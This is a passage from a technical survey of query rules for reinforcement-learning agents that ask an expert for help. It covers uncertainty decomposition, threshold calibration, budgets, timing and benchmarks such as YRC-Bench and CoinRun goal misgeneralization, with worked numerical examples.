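### Limits of the split

With few samples, the estimate of chance is uncertain. Two crossings of the wet passage are both safe 64 percent of the time, and an ensemble fitted closely to two safe crossings would estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as zero. A robot that starts by treating every safety rate as equally likely does better, but its aleatoric estimate is still an average over its guesses about the safety rate.

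| Crossings so far | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| 2, both safe | 60 | 15 |
| 10,000, of which 8,000 safe | 64 | 0.0064 |

Before its first crossing, the robot attributes two thirds of its uncertainty to chance, although it hasn't yet seen any outcomes. The return variance could be anything from 0 to 100, depending on the true safety rate. Hou and colleagues saw a similar problem when they tested a network on predicting pairs of handwritten digits, some random and others fixed. The method that subtracts predicted noise would have sent an agent towards the random pairs for about 400 training steps, until it rewarded both kinds equally.

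In states the agent has never visited, the split between chance and ignorance may have no basis, because both estimates come from networks that are extrapolating. The ensemble's members may all predict the same narrow distribution, which looks like certainty, or the same wide one, which looks like pure chance. Charpentier and colleagues note that neither dropout nor an ensemble of limited size is guaranteed to give meaningful estimates for extreme inputs. PostNet returns to its default for such inputs, so its estimate is large because the designer set the default that way.

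Learning from estimated targets can also turn epistemic uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose two ensemble members disagree about the room in state B, where one predicts 0 and the other 20. If both train the previous state towards a target that pools the two predictions, each learns that the return is 0 or 20 with equal chance. The variance of 100 is then entirely epistemic in the room but entirely aleatoric one step earlier. An agent that asks for help only when epistemic uncertainty is high would ask at the door but not on the way there. Training each member on its own target avoids this.

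Chance can also look like ignorance. Suppose each member learns the value of state A from its own coin tosses and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new outcome. The estimates never settle, and the variance between them is still about 5.3 after a million tosses. Members that learn from the same tosses would differ less. Effects like this may be one reason the ensemble's uncertainty didn't fall in Charpentier and colleagues' tests. Pathak and colleagues' models have an easier task, because they predict observations, which don't depend on the models' own changing estimates.

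All of these methods treat uncertainty from hidden state as chance. The two halls look alike to the robot, so every member of its ensemble learns the same spread of returns for them, and the split is 100 aleatoric + 0 epistemic. HULA asked for help in a partially observed grid because it used the aleatoric part, which a rule based on epistemic uncertainty would have left out.

### Whether the two kinds are separable

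The best argument for separating the two kinds of uncertainty is that it helps in practice. Agents that tried to separate them avoided noisy televisions that trapped other agents. In Charpentier and colleagues' tests, agents that acted on epistemic uncertainty learned faster than those that acted on aleatoric uncertainty. UPER improved on an agent that differed only in how it weighed the two. These results only require the estimates to rank chance outcomes below gaps in knowledge often enough to help, not to be exact.

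The argument against separating chance from ignorance is that the boundary between them depends on the definition, the model and the source of new information. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* criticizes mixed definitions, and the wet passage is an example. For the same two members, one standard formula gives an epistemic part of 3.6 and another gives 19.

Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge that their noise floor equals true chance only if the model can eventually learn everything learnable. A real network has limited capacity, so the floor also includes errors that a better network could remove. They consider this an advantage, because the agent doesn't waste effort on what it can't learn. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm handling a bunch of keys, whose movements follow ordinary physics but are so hard to predict that they behave like noise for the robot.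 For a query rule, including such errors in the floor is a disadvantage, because what the agent can't learn by itself may be what it should ask about.

Whether uncertainty can be reduced also depends on the source of new information. More training can't reduce the uncertainty about Young's hidden bit, even though that uncertainty is epistemic. In the two halls, the uncertainty is aleatoric for the robot, but an expert can remove it.

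These objections limit how far a query rule can rely on the split, but they don't make it useless. If the expert can remove both kinds of uncertainty, the designer may not need to separate them, and the simulated car of Abouelazm and colleagues asks for help when either signal is high. Separating them matters most when the expert can supply knowledge but can't change the odds, because errors in the split then lead directly to wasted or missed questions.

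## Setting the threshold, the budget and the moment of asking

An agent that can calculate the value of a query doesn't need a separate threshold, because it can compare that value with the penalty for asking. Most query rules use a simpler signal, such as a variance, and someone has to choose the level at which the agent asks. That level rarely carries over from one task to another, or even from the start of training to the end.

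### Why a threshold does not transfer

TD errors and differences between Q-values are in units of return, while squared errors and variances are in units of return squared. If a designer multiplies every reward by $c$, every return grows by the same factor, and

$$\mathrm{Var}(cG) = c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(G)$$

Suppose the delivery robot's engineers multiply all rewards by 10, so that the wet passage ends in +100 or −100. Its return variance rises from 64 to 6,400, and the posterior variance after two safe crossings rises from 15 to 1,500. The robot has the same information and the same best route as before, but with a threshold of 50 on the posterior variance, it now asks for help where it used to act alone. A threshold on the standard deviation would also need to change, because the standard deviation grows tenfold.

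The discount factor has a similar effect. If every step adds independent noise with a variance of 1, raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the return variance from 5.3 to 50.3. If the agent is instead unsure about the average reward it will receive forever, with a variance of 1, the same change increases the posterior variance of the value from 100 to 10,000.

Even within one task, the right threshold differs between states. Suppose one action leads another by $m$ on average, and the agent's belief about the difference follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A perfect answer is then worth

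$$\sigma\,\varphi(m/\sigma) - m\,\Phi(-m/\sigma)$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. If a query costs 1 and the actions are tied, the agent should ask once the variance of the difference exceeds 6.3. If one action leads by 5, it should wait until the variance exceeds 50.

### Fixed thresholds in four tasks

*Uncertainty Methods in Active Reinforcement Learning* (Nuttall, 2022), a University of Alberta thesis, shows how much the threshold varies in practice. The agents used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the Q-values. They followed the query rule of Da Silva and colleagues, with a budget of 2,000 requests to a trained teacher. Nuttall compared an ensemble, dropout and a variance network as ways to estimate uncertainty. The variance network predicts both the mean and the variance of its target, so it mainly measures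 randomness.

The thesis used a threshold of 0.05 for Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm), 0.3 for Cartpole (balancing a pole), 0.7 for Mountain Car and 16 for Lunar Lander. The highest is 320 times the lowest, although the agents had the same network design in all four tasks. One figure caption also gives 16 for Mountain Car, but Nuttall did not list 16 among the values tested on that task.

The effect of a given threshold also depended on the signal. The table shows how many requests the agents had made in Cartpole, averaged over 15 runs.

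| Signal | By episode 30 | By episode 50 | By episode 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 1 | 862 | 1,653 |
| Dropout | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Variance network | 262 | 312 | 409 |

The agent with dropout used its whole budget in the first 25 episodes. Its average uncertainty kept rising during training and stayed above 0.3 even after it had learned the task. The ensemble agent made almost no requests in the first 30 episodes, when it had learned the least, perhaps because untrained networks all give similar small values. The agent with a variance network earned the most reward with the fewest requests on this task, but in Mountain Car it used all 2,000 requests by episode 150 and did no better than the ensemble.

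### Percentile thresholds and budgets

A percentile rule avoids the problem of units by comparing the signal with its own recent values. For example, the agent can store the signal's last 1,000 values and ask for help when the current one exceeds 95 percent of them. Multiplying all rewards by 10 then doesn't change when the agent asks, because the current value and the stored ones grow by the same factor.

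The percentile also determines how often the agent asks. If the signal is stable, meaning that current and stored values come from the same distribution, the current value is equally likely to take any rank among them, so it lands in the top 5 percent on about 5 percent of steps. A robot would then ask about 50 times in 1,000 steps whether it has mastered its building or is lost everywhere. The rule picks the steps where the signal is highest, even if the agent doesn't need help on any of them.

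The rate of requests changes only while the signal is changing. Suppose the robot moves to an unfamiliar building, where every uncertainty value is higher than any in its memory. It asks at each of the first 50 steps, until the new values fill 5 percent of the memory. From then on the threshold lies among the new values, and the chance of asking at step $n$ is about $50/n$. By step 1,000 the robot has made about 200 requests and the rate is back to 5 percent, although it may know no more about the building than when it arrived. If the engineers had frozen the threshold at its old level, the robot would have kept asking until its uncertainty fell.

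Percentiles work well with a fixed budget. An agent with 50 requests for 1,000 steps can start at the 95th percentile. If it has used 30 requests after 200 steps, it has 20 left for 800 steps and should move to the 97.5th. *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) does something similar for an image classifier that keeps learning, using a controller that adjusts the threshold according to the gap between the share of examples queried so far and the target share. The classifier's signal can take only a few values, which makes the query rate harder to control. An ensemble of five members voting between two actions has the same limitation, because the number of votes against the majority can only be 0, 1 or 2.

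Nuttall's adaptive rule starts the percentile at 75 and adjusts it according to the agent's returns. The percentile rises by 5 points if the latest return is at least the average of recent ones and falls by 5 if it is lower, so an improving agent asks less often. The table compares this rule with the fixed thresholds, using the total reward in test episodes during training.

| Task | No advice | Ensemble, fixed / adaptive | Dropout, fixed / adaptive | Variance network, fixed / adaptive |
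|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1,166 | 1,254 / 1,313 | 1,212 / 1,238 | 1,463 / 1,385 |
| Acrobot | −15,176 | −12,857 / −11,907 | −13,959 / −14,414 | −11,154 / −11,363 |
| Mountain Car | −11,712 | −10,818 / −10,796 | −11,506 / −11,338 | −10,906 / −10,720 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,135 | 1,992 / 934 | 1,858 / 1,557 | 1,967 / 3,227 |

The adaptive rule did better in seven of the twelve comparisons, mostly by amounts close to or below the statistical error. Matching the fixed thresholds is a good result, because Nuttall had tuned them to each task. Outside Cartpole, the agents still used up their 2,000 requests fairly quickly, so Nuttall repeated the adaptive tests with 8,000.

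Judging success against recent episodes has a flaw. In Mountain Car, an agent that never reaches the goal earns −200 in every episode. Each return then equals the recent average, so the rule as printed keeps raising the percentile until the agent almost stops asking for help.

### Thresholds calibrated to an error rate

A designer can also choose a threshold by how often it would lead to each kind of mistake, using runs in which the agent acted alone and the outcome is known. To limit missed failures, the designer records the signal's peak in each failed run and, with 39 such runs, sets the threshold at the second-lowest peak. If the next failed run resembles these, its peak is equally likely to take any of 40 ranks, so the chance that it falls below the threshold and the agent fails without asking is 2 in 40, or 5 percent. To limit false alarms, the designer sets the threshold at the 95th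 percentile of the peaks in successful runs. The agent then asks in about 5 percent of the runs it would have completed alone.

Limiting missed failures doesn't limit unnecessary requests, or vice versa. If the signal were unrelated to failure, a threshold that caught 95 percent of failed runs would also trigger requests in 95 percent of successful ones. Another reason for caution is that none of the three methods in Nuttall's results gave well-calibrated uncertainty about Q-values, and they mostly underestimated it.

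Some calibrated thresholds control only how often the agent asks. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) has the learner ask for help in states that its data cover poorly, and sets the threshold using states that no expert has labelled. The user chooses a rate that controls the expected share of states in which the learner asks. The threshold can't be calibrated against the learner's mistakes, because without labels there is no record of them.

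Calibration on past runs also stops being reliable when conditions change, unless the designer can simulate the new conditions in advance. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, present ConformalDAgger, which recalibrates while the robot works. The robot imitates an expert and builds an interval around each action it predicts. Whenever the expert acts, the robot updates the interval's width $q$:

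$$q \leftarrow q + \eta\,(\mathrm{err} - \alpha)$$

Here err is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the interval (a miss) and 0 if it fell inside (a hit), $\alpha$ is the miss rate the designer accepts, and $\eta$ sets the step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a miss widens the interval by $0.9\eta$ and a hit narrows it by $0.1\eta$, so the width settles when one expert action in ten falls outside. If the expert acts only with probability $p$, the robot divides the step by $p$ to make up for the times the expert doesn't act.

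In the long run, the share of misses approaches $\alpha$ even if the expert's behaviour changes, but the guarantee is weak over short runs. If errors are no larger than 1, the step size is 0.1 and the expert answers every time, the share of misses after $T$ steps can differ from $\alpha$ by up to $11/T$. Attempts in the simulated tests lasted at most 100 steps, and at 100 steps this bound is 0.11.

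The robot asks for help when its interval is wider than a threshold, which Zhao and colleagues tuned by hand so that the robot would ask few questions at first. Calibration gives the interval's width a stable meaning here but does not determine the threshold.

In one test, the expert changed where it wanted a cup placed. The share of steps with expert input rose from about 20 to 60 percent with ConformalDAgger, but stayed near 30 percent with a rule based on ensemble disagreement. The ensemble had learned only from the old demonstrations, so the change was unlikely to increase disagreement among its members. When the expert's preference stayed the same, the two methods performed about equally well.

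The simulated expert also stepped in at random on 20 percent of steps, which gave the robot unrequested evidence. An agent that hears from the expert only when it asks would get no such evidence in state D, where it is confident and wrong. Making a few requests at random moments could provide that evidence.

### Commitment and cooldown in simulated driving

Abouelazm and colleagues combine a percentile rule with limits on how long each request lasts. They train a driving agent in CARLA, an open simulator, using several network heads that each predict the quantiles of the agent's return.

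The aleatoric signal is the variance within the lower tail of the returns for the car's intended action. To compute the epistemic signal, the car averages each head's lower quantiles for each action, takes the variance of these averages across heads, and then averages the variances over all actions.

The car keeps recent values of each signal in a separate buffer and asks for help when either signal exceeds a set percentile of its own buffer. The paper doesn't give the percentile. If it were the 90th for both and the signals' distributions were stable, the car would ask on 10 to 20 percent of eligible steps, depending on how often both signals exceeded their thresholds on the same step.

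Abouelazm and colleagues expect requests to become rarer as the car's uncertainty falls. With a rolling buffer, requests stay rarer only while uncertainty keeps falling. Once uncertainty levels off, the request rate returns to the share set by the percentile.

After each request, the expert drives for several steps, called the commitment period, and the car then can't ask again until a cooldown ends. The table shows success rates at junctions the car had not seen in training, for the version whose epistemic signal uses the lower quantiles. The advice budget is 50 percent of training steps unless the table gives another figure.

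| Commitment and cooldown, in steps | Success at 75% of maximum traffic | Success at full traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| 1 and 1 | 67.3% | 52.7% |
| 5 and 5 | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| 10 and 10 | 69.6% | 59.3% |
| 20 and 10 | 71.2% | 60.0% |
| 10 and 20 | 65.9% | 53.4% |
| 5 and 5, budget 25% | 69.4% | 57.7% |
| 5 and 5, budget 75% | 64.2% | 47.1% |
| 5 and 5, budget 75%, early stopping | 72.1% | 59.3% |

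Single steps of advice brought no clear benefit. When the two periods are equal, the expert can drive at most half the time, whether each lasts 1, 5 or 10 steps. Longer periods gave better results under the same limit, which suggests that the car learns more from seeing a whole manoeuvre than from scattered corrections. The 75 percent budget did worse than no advice, which Abouelazm and colleagues attribute to the car relying too much on an expert who is absent after training. But results within a setting typically varied by 3 to 10 percentage points, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

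Early stopping lets the car take back control before the commitment period ends. The car estimates the probability that its own action is better than the expert's and takes over when this exceeds $\lambda\rho^t$, a threshold that falls with each step $t$ of advice. Suppose the car values its own action at 8 and the expert's at 6, each with a variance of 4. The difference has a mean of 2 and a variance of 8, so the probability is 0.76. With $\lambda = \rho = 0.9$, the car takes over after two steps, when the threshold has fallen to 0.73. Early stopping compensated for the excessive 75 percent budget, but it slightly lowered success with a 50 percent budget.

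Early stopping and cooldowns would both be riskier in a deployed car. If the car were confident but wrong, early stopping would end the expert's help almost at once. A cooldown would block a request for help however high the signal rose.

After training, Abouelazm and colleagues used a fixed threshold for the car's emergency braking. In full traffic, this braking raised the success rate from 60.7 to 67.2 percent.

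### Asking while help still works

The threshold affects when the agent asks as well as how often. In the dry corridor, the return variance is 64 at the wet passage and is multiplied by 0.81 with each step away from it. The robot first asks at the passage if the threshold is 60, and three steps earlier if it is 30. If an operator needs four steps to take over, the threshold has to be below 27.5, even if this causes unnecessary requests elsewhere.

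Some signals give no warning. The TD error in state D rises only after the loss, and a robot's uncertainty may rise only once it is falling down the stairs. A late signal can help only if the agent can still leave the bad state.

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, studied irreversible states, from which the agent can't return to its starting situation by itself. For example, a robot arm may push an object off the table. In their method, PAINT, the agent receives a reward of $R_{\min} - \epsilon$ at every step in such a state, which is lower than any reward in the task. Because the agent never gets out, the value there is

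$$\frac{R_{\min} - \epsilon}{1 - \gamma}$$

With $R_{\min} = 0$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is −10. The Bellman equation passes the low value back to earlier actions, so the agent learns to avoid those that lead there.

In PAINT, a classifier learns to recognise when the agent is stuck, and the agent then asks a person to reset the environment. The classifier learns from a person's labels of which states are irreversible. Every state that follows an irreversible one is also irreversible, so a binary search can find the first one in a run of 10,000 steps with about 14 questions. In difficult object-handling tasks, PAINT needed around 100 interventions in 3 million training steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods.

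These requests come after the mistake, which is early enough when a person can put the object back on the table. Asking doesn't help a delivery robot that is already wrecked in a stairwell. It would have to ask before the fall, when it estimates a low value for its current state, and it can learn that value only from earlier falls, preferably in a simulator.

An agent with a limited budget should also avoid requests that can't succeed. The web agent in *When and What to Teach* uses past outcomes to estimate whether its teacher can fix the current failure.

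The best moment to ask also depends on whether the help is for learning or for the task at hand. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how the timing affects learning. A simulated robot arm had to open a drawer and grasp an object in an unfamiliar position. An expert took over at one of six fixed steps and finished the task. The researchers then retrained copies of the same policy, each on the same number of expert actions. The retrained policy succeeded 42 percent of the time if the expert had taken over immediately, and 78 percent if the expert had taken over at step 80. When the expert took over early, much of the training data showed the arm opening the drawer, which it could already do.

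Waiting for a failure also reduced what the robot learned. For each of 15 combinations of task and robot model, the researchers collected full demonstrations and takeovers triggered by a failure. In 12 of the 15, retraining on the takeovers gave a lower success rate than retraining on the full demonstrations, probably because a recording that starts late can miss part of what the robot needs to learn.

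TimelyDAgger tries to find the right moment by adjusting its threshold after each takeover. Its signal measures how far the policy's internal features lie from those in successful demonstrations. The initial threshold is a high quantile of the signal's peaks in successful runs, which limits false alarms. If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last motion, the method treats the request as too late and lowers the threshold. If the robot would have acted much as the expert did, the method treats the request as too early and raises it. The update is

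$$\text{threshold} \leftarrow \text{threshold} \cdot e^{-\beta y}$$

where $y$ is 1 for a late request, −1 for an early one and 0 otherwise. With $\beta = 0.1$, seven late requests in a row halve the threshold. The change is proportional, so a designer could use the same update for a variance in any units.

Policies retrained on TimelyDAgger's data had the highest success rate in 13 of the 15 combinations. But the threshold changes only after a takeover, so if it starts so high that the robot never asks for help, it stays there no matter how often the robot fails.

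These success rates measure what the robot learned, not whether asking when it did saved the task in progress. Zhao and colleagues assume that the expert can finish the task from any state in which it takes over, so asking late does no harm in that attempt. Near a stairwell, a robot that asks too late may fall, which is worse than wasting some of the expert's time by asking early. An agent that needs help with its current task should therefore ask earlier than one collecting data for retraining.

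### Making the request an action

A designer can make asking one of the agent's actions, instead of setting a threshold on a signal, and let the agent ask when that looks best. Singi and colleagues' penalty-trained agents chose this way, judging actions by average return. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) made the choice also depend on epistemic uncertainty.

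Their agent sees an image of a handwritten digit and earns 1 for naming it correctly and 0 otherwise. An eleventh action, which represents asking for help, always earns 0.25, but nobody tells the agent that this action is safe. The agent trains an ensemble of networks to predict the reward of every action, then optimises its choices against the worst $k$ of $N$ reward functions drawn from the ensemble. A smaller $k/N$ makes the agent more pessimistic.

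Suppose the agent must either name a particular digit or ask, and a share $p$ of the networks predict a reward of 1 for that digit while the rest predict 0. The average reward for naming it is $p$, so an agent that maximises the average asks only if $p$ is below 0.25. With $k = 1$, naming the digit earns 1 only if all $N$ draws predict 1, which has probability $p^N$. For $N = 10$, the agent asks unless at least 87 percent of the networks predict 1, and for $N = 20$ unless at least 93 percent do.

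In the tests, the agents learned on digits and then saw images of clothing and letters. When the agent optimised its choice for one image at a time with $k = 1$ and $N = 20$, it asked for help on 89 percent of the clothing images and 68 percent of the letters, but only 2 percent of new digits. The letters it didn't ask about, such as o and s, resembled digits. An agent that relied on a single network asked for help on only about 2 percent of the clothing images.

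The result depended heavily on how the researchers posed the problem. When the agent optimised one policy for all images together, it asked on only 29 percent of the clothing images and 6 percent of the letters. In this setup, the worst reward functions are those that are worst on average over all images, so the agent guards less against a mistake on any one image.

This approach removes the problem of units, because the agent makes the same choices if a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, including the reward for asking. The agent can also take into account whether help is available. In another version of the task, asking earned a small reward when a signal showed that help was available and a large penalty otherwise. On clothing images, the pessimistic agents asked often when the signal showed that help was available and never when it didn't.

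But the designer still has to choose the reward for asking and the degree of pessimism, and a fixed reward doesn't reflect what the answer is worth. In state B, both actions lead to the same room, worth either 0 or 20, so advice can't help. If asking earns a fixed 9, a pessimistic agent asks because it might otherwise get 0. If the designer instead models asking as following the expert's advice with a penalty of 1, asking earns −1 or 19. Either way, this is 1 less than acting alone, so no degree of pessimism makes the agent ask.

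The method also requires a lot of computation. Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 networks for each task, and their implementation needs a table of states and an exact evaluation of the policy in every round. The method covers uncertainty about rewards but not about where actions lead, so it would not represent uncertainty about whether a robot will slip. The agent also needs enough data to learn that asking is safe. When the researchers added slight noise to the rewards and used only 1 percent of the training images, greater pessimism no longer made the agent ask more often.

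## Testing the query rule and finding where it fails

The designer of a query rule has to show that the agent asks at better moments than it would under a simpler rule, and has to find the situations in which the agent fails to ask when it should. A higher return with an expert available doesn't show that the rule works, because a good expert can raise the return no matter when the agent asks.

### Return against number of queries

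The basic test is a curve. The designer runs the agent with a range of thresholds, from one that never triggers a request to one that always does, and plots the average return against the average number of queries. The plot should use the number of queries the agent actually made, because each answer changes which states it meets next. The curve needs five comparisons:

- Never asking gives the return without help.
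- Always asking gives the expert's return. This is not necessarily the maximum, since an agent and an expert with different strengths can do better together than either does alone.
- Asking at random, at the same rate, shows how much of the gain comes simply from having an expert.
- Action-probability measures rely on the probabilities that the policy gives to its actions. For example, the agent asks when its most likely action has a low probability. This comparison shows whether the value function adds anything to what the policy already reveals.
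- Novelty detection makes the agent ask when an observation looks unlike those from training, whatever its value.

Suppose an agent gets a return of 4 without help, 7 with ten queries per episode chosen by the rule, and 6.5 with ten queries at random times. Choosing when to ask then accounts for only 0.5 of the total gain of 3.

Random asking can be hard to beat. Suppose an episode has ten steps at which the expert could prevent a failure, and help at any one of them is enough. An agent that asks on a random 10 percent of steps gets help in time in 65 percent of such episodes, but in only 10 percent if a single step matters. Random requests should also bring help for the same number of steps as the query rule's requests. If the expert takes over for five steps per request under the rule, it should take over for five under random asking too, or the test can't separate the effect of timing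 from the effect of duration.

The designer also needs to test each rule on enough episodes. If the score is either 10 or 0 and the agent succeeds half the time, the average score over 1,000 episodes has a standard error of 0.16. Two rules tested on separate sets of 1,000 episodes would have to differ by about 0.45 for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance. Testing both rules on the same levels usually reduces the noise, but the designer should still repeat the training, because two agents trained in the same way can behave differently.

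With a simulator, the designer can check the query rule more directly. The designer saves a state, runs the rest of the episode many times with the expert's action and many times with the agent's own, and compares the average returns. The difference is the real value of a query in that state. Repeating this for states where the agent asked and states where it didn't reveals wasted queries and missed ones.

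### Four probes

Average results over a whole environment can hide why a query rule fails. A designer can find out why by adding small situations where the right decision is known. States A to D, used earlier to show what a query is worth, can serve as these tests. A query again costs 1, and the expert can only name an action.

- Pure noise (state A): both doors pay 0 or 20 on a fresh coin toss, and the agent has trained there until its estimates settled.
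- An irrelevant unknown (state B): both doors lead to the same unvisited room, worth either 0 or 20.
- A decisive unknown (state C): one door pays a familiar 10, and the other leads to an unvisited room worth either 0 or 20.
- A confident shift (state D): the agent has learned that one door pays 10 and the other 0. After training, the designer changes the first payoff to −50 without changing anything the agent can see.

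The designer should draw the value of an unvisited room once for each trained agent and then keep it fixed. If the value changed between episodes during training, the agent would learn to treat the variation as randomness in the environment, and the members of an ensemble would agree about it. The probe would then test uncertainty due to chance instead of uncertainty due to lack of experience.

The table shows what each signal should be if the agent estimates it perfectly and considers both values of an unvisited room equally likely.

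| Probe | Squared TD error | Return variance | Posterior variance of the value | Should the agent ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 100 on every visit | 100 | 0 | No |
| Irrelevant unknown | 100, but only after the first visit | 0 | 100 for both doors | No |
| Decisive unknown | 100, but only after trying the unknown door | 0 | 100 for the unknown door, 0 for the other | Yes |
| Confident shift | 3,600, but only after the loss | 0 | 0 | Yes |

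None of the three signals gives the right decision on all four probes. Estimating the query's value from an ensemble gives the right decision on the first three, provided the ensemble members disagree about the unvisited room. If an agent never asks on the decisive unknown, its ensemble members probably agree without evidence.

No signal computed from the agent's own estimates can reveal the confident shift in advance, so the designer should measure how many losses the agent incurs before it asks for help. An agent that monitors recent TD errors could ask on its second visit, while one that relies on a frozen ensemble never would. A second version of this probe adds a visible change, such as water on the floor, to test whether the agent notices a shift it can observe.

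With an expert who can remove chance, the agent should ask on the noise probe as well.

### YRC-Bench

In 2025, Danesh and colleagues used 23 methods to train more than 2,600 query rules and compared them on their benchmark, YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"). It has 19 simulated environments: three grid worlds, 11 video games with automatically generated levels, and five tasks in which a robot arm follows written instructions.

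The agent, or novice, trains alone. It first has access to the expert when it faces new and harder tasks, and it can't inspect the expert's reasoning. One grid world grows from 5×5 to 8×8 cells, the games switch from easy to hard levels, and the robot arm has to handle objects with new shapes and colours. The query rule chooses between novice and expert at every step, so it also decides when the expert hands back control.

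Each step the expert takes reduces the return by a fraction $\alpha$ of the expert's average reward. Users may want different values of $\alpha$, so Danesh and colleagues plot the return after this deduction against $\alpha$ and measure the area under the curve. They use six values of $\alpha$ up to 1, with 1,600 episodes for each, and repeatedly draw samples of 256 episodes to estimate the uncertainty of the result.

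Suppose an expert earns 0.1 per step over 100 steps, for a total of 10, and the novice alone earns 4. Always using the expert earns $10 - 10\alpha$, which gives an area of 5 as $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. Never asking gives an area of 4. A rule that uses the expert for 20 steps and earns 8 before costs earns $8 - 2\alpha$ after them, which gives an area of 7. The area is a fair summary when the cost is unknown. A designer who knows the cost should compare rules at that cost, because two rules with the same area can differ greatly at a given cost.

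The 23 methods fall into these groups:

- Three fixed rules: always ask, never ask, and toss a fair coin at every step.
- Random asking with a tuned probability.
- Five action-probability measures, such as the highest probability, the gap between the top two, and the entropy of all of them.
- Seven versions of Deep SVDD, a novelty detector. It learns to map training observations close to a central point and treats distance from that point as novelty. The versions use different combinations of the raw observation, the novice's internal features and its action probabilities.
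- Seven versions of an oracle, a rule trained by reinforcement learning on the test tasks with the expert present. A real designer couldn't do this, but it shows what a better rule could achieve.

Most of these methods need a threshold or a probability, and the designer must choose it without access to the expert or the new tasks. Danesh and colleagues choose it by simulating the test with weaker agents.

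| Role | Real test | Simulated test |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that may need help | Trained novice | Weakened novice |
| Expert | Real expert | Trained novice |
| Tasks | New, harder tasks | Training tasks |

For the grids and games, they made the weakened novice by halving its training, and for the robot arm they used a copy trained on 10 demonstrations instead of 100. They tried thresholds at every tenth percentile of the confidence scores and kept the one with the highest return. The simulation requires a rough idea of how badly the real novice will do on the new tasks, because the weakened novice should do about as badly on the old ones.

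Rules tuned in this way beat the fixed rules in 14 of the 19 environments. Choosing thresholds under the real test conditions instead barely improved most results, so the simulation was a good substitute. But the researchers had left out environments where they couldn't make a suitable weakened novice, and they report that the simulation worked poorly in many of those. A designer who can't match the novice's future performance shouldn't expect the same success.

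No method was best in more than three environments. Random asking with a tuned probability beat more sophisticated methods in several environments, which suggests that those methods may not have identified the right moments to ask. The action-probability measures clearly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, but Danesh and colleagues used Deep SVDD with its default settings and tried no other novelty detector, so the comparison between the two approaches remains unsettled.

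Oracle rules, which were trained on the test tasks, performed substantially better than the candidate rules in 10 environments, showing that there was room for improvement. In a task where the robot arm packs pairs of objects into boxes, even the weakest oracle scored 0.83, compared with 0.73 for the best candidate rule, and the gaps in the other four arm tasks were larger. Simple thresholds came close to the oracles in only three environments. In one of them, a grid with deadly lava, the novice was confident on safe ground and unsure near the edge.

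The 23 methods did not include value-uncertainty rules, so the benchmark doesn't show whether ensemble disagreement, return variance or Bellman error would have beaten random asking. It does give an indirect reason for caution about them. In 15 environments, oracles given the raw observation did better than those given only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. If those features contain little usable information about when the novice needs help, a value estimate computed from them may not contain much either.

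*YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the later journal version, keeps the unsupervised setting under the name YRC-0, along with the simulated validation and the method of replacing one component at a time. The novices in the grids and games already train a network that estimates the value of each state, so a designer could fill the gap within the same framework by training several of these networks and using their disagreement as a signal. But state values alone wouldn't show whether the networks disagree about the best action, so a full test would need separate Q-values. The weakened novice's shorter training may also leave its ensemble with more disagreement, in which case a threshold tuned on it would be too high for the fully trained novice.

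### Asking too late in CoinRun

An agent can be skilled and confident but pursue the wrong goal. This happens in goal misgeneralization, where the agent learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but not after deployment. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether asking for help can correct this.

The experiments used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing otherwise. During training, the coin is always at the far right, but in the test levels it can be anywhere. An agent that has learned to run to the right reaches the coin every time in training, but in testing it often jumps over the coin and continues to the wall.

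The researchers trained one agent on the original levels and a second, the expert, on the changed ones. When the first agent asked for help, it took the expert's action for that step. The researchers ran each method on 1,000 levels and plotted the average reward against the share of steps on which the agent asked for help.

Using any of five measures based on the agent's action probabilities to decide when to ask for help raised the reward above what the agent earned alone, even when it asked very rarely. The five measures gave similar results. However, the agent usually asked at the far-right wall, where the coin had been during training, after it had already passed the coin. It rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of the level.

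The rate of requests also suggests that the agent was about as confident overall in the changed levels as in training. Trinh and colleagues set their thresholds at percentiles of the training scores. With a threshold at the 20th percentile of confidence, the agent asked for help on about 20 percent of steps in the changed levels, and other percentiles gave a similarly close match. If its confidence had generally been lower there, it would have asked more often.

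Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD. On the raw image, it did only slightly better than the action-probability measures, perhaps because the coin covers very few pixels. It did better on the agent's internal features. With these features, the agent asked for help throughout the level, but its requests had no visible connection to the coin's position.

Random asking did significantly better than the action-probability measures and about as well as the novelty detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random asking did well because its requests also come early in the level, when the expert can still guide the agent to the coin. A test needs a baseline such as random asking because all five action-probability measures would have looked successful if compared only with the return without help.

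To see how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two rules directly on the changed levels. Both earned far more than every other method and more than the expert alone. The rule that used the raw image made the agent ask on 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was visible and on none when it wasn't. The rule that used only the agent's internal features made it ask more often when the coin wasn't visible (13.4 percent of steps) than when it was (6.1 percent). Most of its requests came near ledges, which were a good place to ask because many coins lay on them.

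These rates suggest that the agent's internal features don't represent the coin at all. Running to the right was enough to succeed in training, so training put no pressure on the features to encode the coin's position. A query rule that relies only on those features can't respond to the coin having moved, whatever threshold the designer chooses.

### Low Bellman error with the wrong goal

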